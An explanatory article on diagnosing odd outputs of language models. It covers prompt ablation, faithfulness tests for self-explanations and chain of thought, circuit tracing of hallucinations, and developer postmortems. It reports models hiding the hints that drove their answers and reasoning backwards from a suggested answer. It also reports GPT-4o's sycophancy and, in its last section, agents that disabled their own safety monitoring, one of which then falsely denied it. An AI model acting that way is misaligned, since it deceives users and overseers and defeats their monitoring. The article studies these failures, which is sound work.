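Suppose the bank's chatbot says that customers have 14 days to appeal a refusal, when the correct figure is 30. The prompt contains several bank documents. Deleting an old leaflet cuts the probability of "14" from 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 2.9 in natural log probability, and deleting any other document changes it little. The leaflet is therefore the likely source. But if two documents contained the old figure, deleting either one alone might have no effect, and the analyst would have to delete documents in pairs. The analyst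 can answer "why 14 rather than 30?" by measuring how each deletion changes the difference between the log probabilities of the two figures.

*Training-data attribution* looks for the cause of an unusual output in the training data. Ideally, researchers would remove some training examples, retrain the model and check whether the output disappears. Retraining a large model takes far too much computation to do this routinely, so they estimate the effect with methods such as influence functions. Searching the training data for the odd phrase takes less computation, but a match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase there.

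### Asking the model

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model generates its explanation of an answer by the same process as the answer itself, without access to information about that process. The explanation may therefore give a plausible reason for the answer rather than the actual one. Asking for an explanation may also influence the decision, so the model may explain a different answer from the one that puzzled the user.

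*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a definition that researchers can test. They insert a detail into the prompt and check whether the decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if it changed the decision. Over many insertions, the score is

φ = Corr(*I*, *M*),

where *I* is 1 if the detail changed the decision and 0 otherwise, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the detail and 0 otherwise. Suppose 40 of 100 inserted details change a decision, and the explanations mention 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. The correlation is then 0.58. Counting only omissions would give a score of 75%, but a model could raise that to 100% by mentioning everything, which would help nobody find the cause.

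Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer. It then guessed how the first model would answer a similar question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure is

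gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 75% to 80% has a gain of 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced self-explanations with explanations from other models that had given the same answer, the average gains for the five model families were 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for self-explanations. Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but if so, that knowledge adds little to what an outsider could infer.

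In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the principle, though a respectable reason, didn't decide the outcome.

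Some of the failures occur because the model's answers vary between runs, which makes perfect prediction impossible. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91%, while the explanations achieved 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes. The study covers choices between two answers, and Mayne and colleagues call free text an open problem.

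Training can make self-explanations more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used feature attribution to build one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained models on them. Faithfulness improved on all three tasks, and there were signs of improvement on tasks the models weren't trained on. But attribution methods often disagree, so a model trained this way may also learn the errors of the method used to build its examples.

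### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer. To test whether the reasoning includes the real cause of an answer, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning included an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the hint. The table covers the 10,276 switches that followed a written hint.

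| Hint | Share of switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |
| **All five** | **69.7%** |

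The models' reasoning omitted the cause about 30% of the time. The rate ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60% for Seed-1.6-Flash, with no clear relation to model size. Models most often left out social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, which a user might introduce without noticing.

These percentages depend heavily on the test and on how acknowledgement is judged. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 study Young built on, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, while Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model may all have contributed to the difference. When Young searched the reasoning for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges, the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A search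 for "professor" also counts reasoning that mentions the professor but then claims to rely on something else.

Newer models have replaced all the models in these studies and in Mayne and colleagues'. Models differ too much to assume that the newer ones omit causes at the same rate.

A developer who hides the reasoning and shows users only the final answer removes most of the evidence about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of Young's cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which seems to use largely the same data, reports that in 55.4% of cases the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompts told the models to select one answer, so the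 models had little reason to discuss the hint again.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few sentences can't contain everything a large network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models a larger computing budget made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The study also showed that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even when they don't mention it.

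This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether. But it is less reassuring to someone trying to explain an odd answer, because the hint missing from the reasoning is what they need to know about. Whatever the reasoning contains, they can look for the hint by deleting suspicious parts of the prompt and asking again.

### Tracing an invented answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the cause of an unusual output inside the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method, which has five steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic.

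1. Train a *replacement model* that imitates parts of the original using 30 million internal units. Researchers call these units "features" as well, but they are patterns inside the network rather than inputs. Each is active on only a few texts, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. Run a prompt, and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original.
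3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the next token, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*.
4. Remove the unimportant connections and group features with related meanings.
5. Strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The replacement model is a surrogate, so it may have low fidelity on the very prompt that matters. The last step is therefore essential.

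One case concerns *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Batkin isn't a known athlete, and the model had guessed a likely next word. In its usual role as an assistant, the same model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues investigated why the responses differed.

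"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a group of "can't answer" features that lead the model to decline to answer. Any question to the assistant activates these features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that mark a familiar name or a known answer suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

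To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, in one case chess, instead of declining to answer. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

They then examined a mistake that they hadn't induced. When they asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on the study's team. Several of the familiarity features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer about Karpathy too.

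The model answered rather than declining because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it had not learned which papers he wrote. This doesn't explain why it chose that particular paper. Lindsey and colleagues consider the choice a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is well known in that field, but they didn't trace how the model made it.

The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, though the account suggests it should have been. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando and colleagues, provides separate support. It uses a different method to identify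 internal directions for known and unknown entities. These directions could make a model decline questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

Other hallucinations may have a different cause. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because Chicago and Obama often appear together in its training data. The paper suggests that such an error may look the same inside the model as correct recall, since both draw on associations with Obama. Checking whether the name is familiar to the model would not catch this error.

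Circuit tracing can also show when a model's written reasoning misrepresents its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. When a user asked for five times that cosine and suggested that the result was 4, the model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently led to the new one. An outsider could have run that last test just by querying the model, and discovered that the written steps depended on the suggestion, but not that the model had divided it by 5.

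Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected the published cases from these successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding a graph usually takes a trained person one to two hours, plus time for testing. The method is therefore best suited to outputs that are important enough to justify the work and that simpler tests can't explain.

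### When developers explain odd behaviour

Sometimes a model's behaviour changes for millions of users at once, and the developer publishes an account of what happened. A useful account includes a cause, a test of that cause and a way to prevent a repeat. Three accounts from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, differ widely on these points.

| Behaviour | Names a cause? | Tests it? | Says what would prevent a repeat? |
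|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o (2025) | Several suspected causes | Not separately | Yes, mainly by catching it before release |
| Mentions of goblins (April 2026) | Yes | Largely | Yes, by changing the training |
| Two agent incidents (October 2026) | No | No | In part |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised refined training and more guardrails, without much detail on either. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's longer follow-up to a good postmortem of a service outage.

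The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI adjusts a model to score well on a set of *reward signals*. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. Restoring the old version showed that the update was responsible but did not show which part of it was.

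OpenAI's account is more convincing about why nobody stopped the release than about what caused the flattery. The company did not test for flattery before release, the model did well on other tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. It said it would add tests for flattery, let behaviour problems block a release, and offer some users early access to give feedback. With these measures, OpenAI should catch the same fault earlier, even if the suspected cause is wrong.

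The company had better evidence a year later in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The first clue came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

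OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the habit in that personality but not elsewhere, so the team tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit had spread. The team also searched later training data, some of it written by earlier models, and found many examples containing goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

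This explanation is well supported because each step implies a prediction that the data could have contradicted. The missing test is to train the same model without the reward and check whether it still mentions goblins unusually often. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the team found the cause. GPT-5.5 also overused goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

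In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which AI agents had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". In both cases, the agent considered whether to keep the safeguards and treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. This shows where the error occurred, but not why the models read the instructions that way. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that describes the behaviour without giving its cause.

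One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done. Investigators can use a record of the commands an agent ran to establish what it did, though not why, so they don't have to rely on its own account of its actions.

Admitting that the cause is unknown is more useful than offering an untested explanation, because it keeps people looking for it. ABC News reports that OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether models tend to evade it. This protection could prevent a repeat even if nobody finds the cause, but it wouldn't stop an agent from reading too much permission into another instruction.
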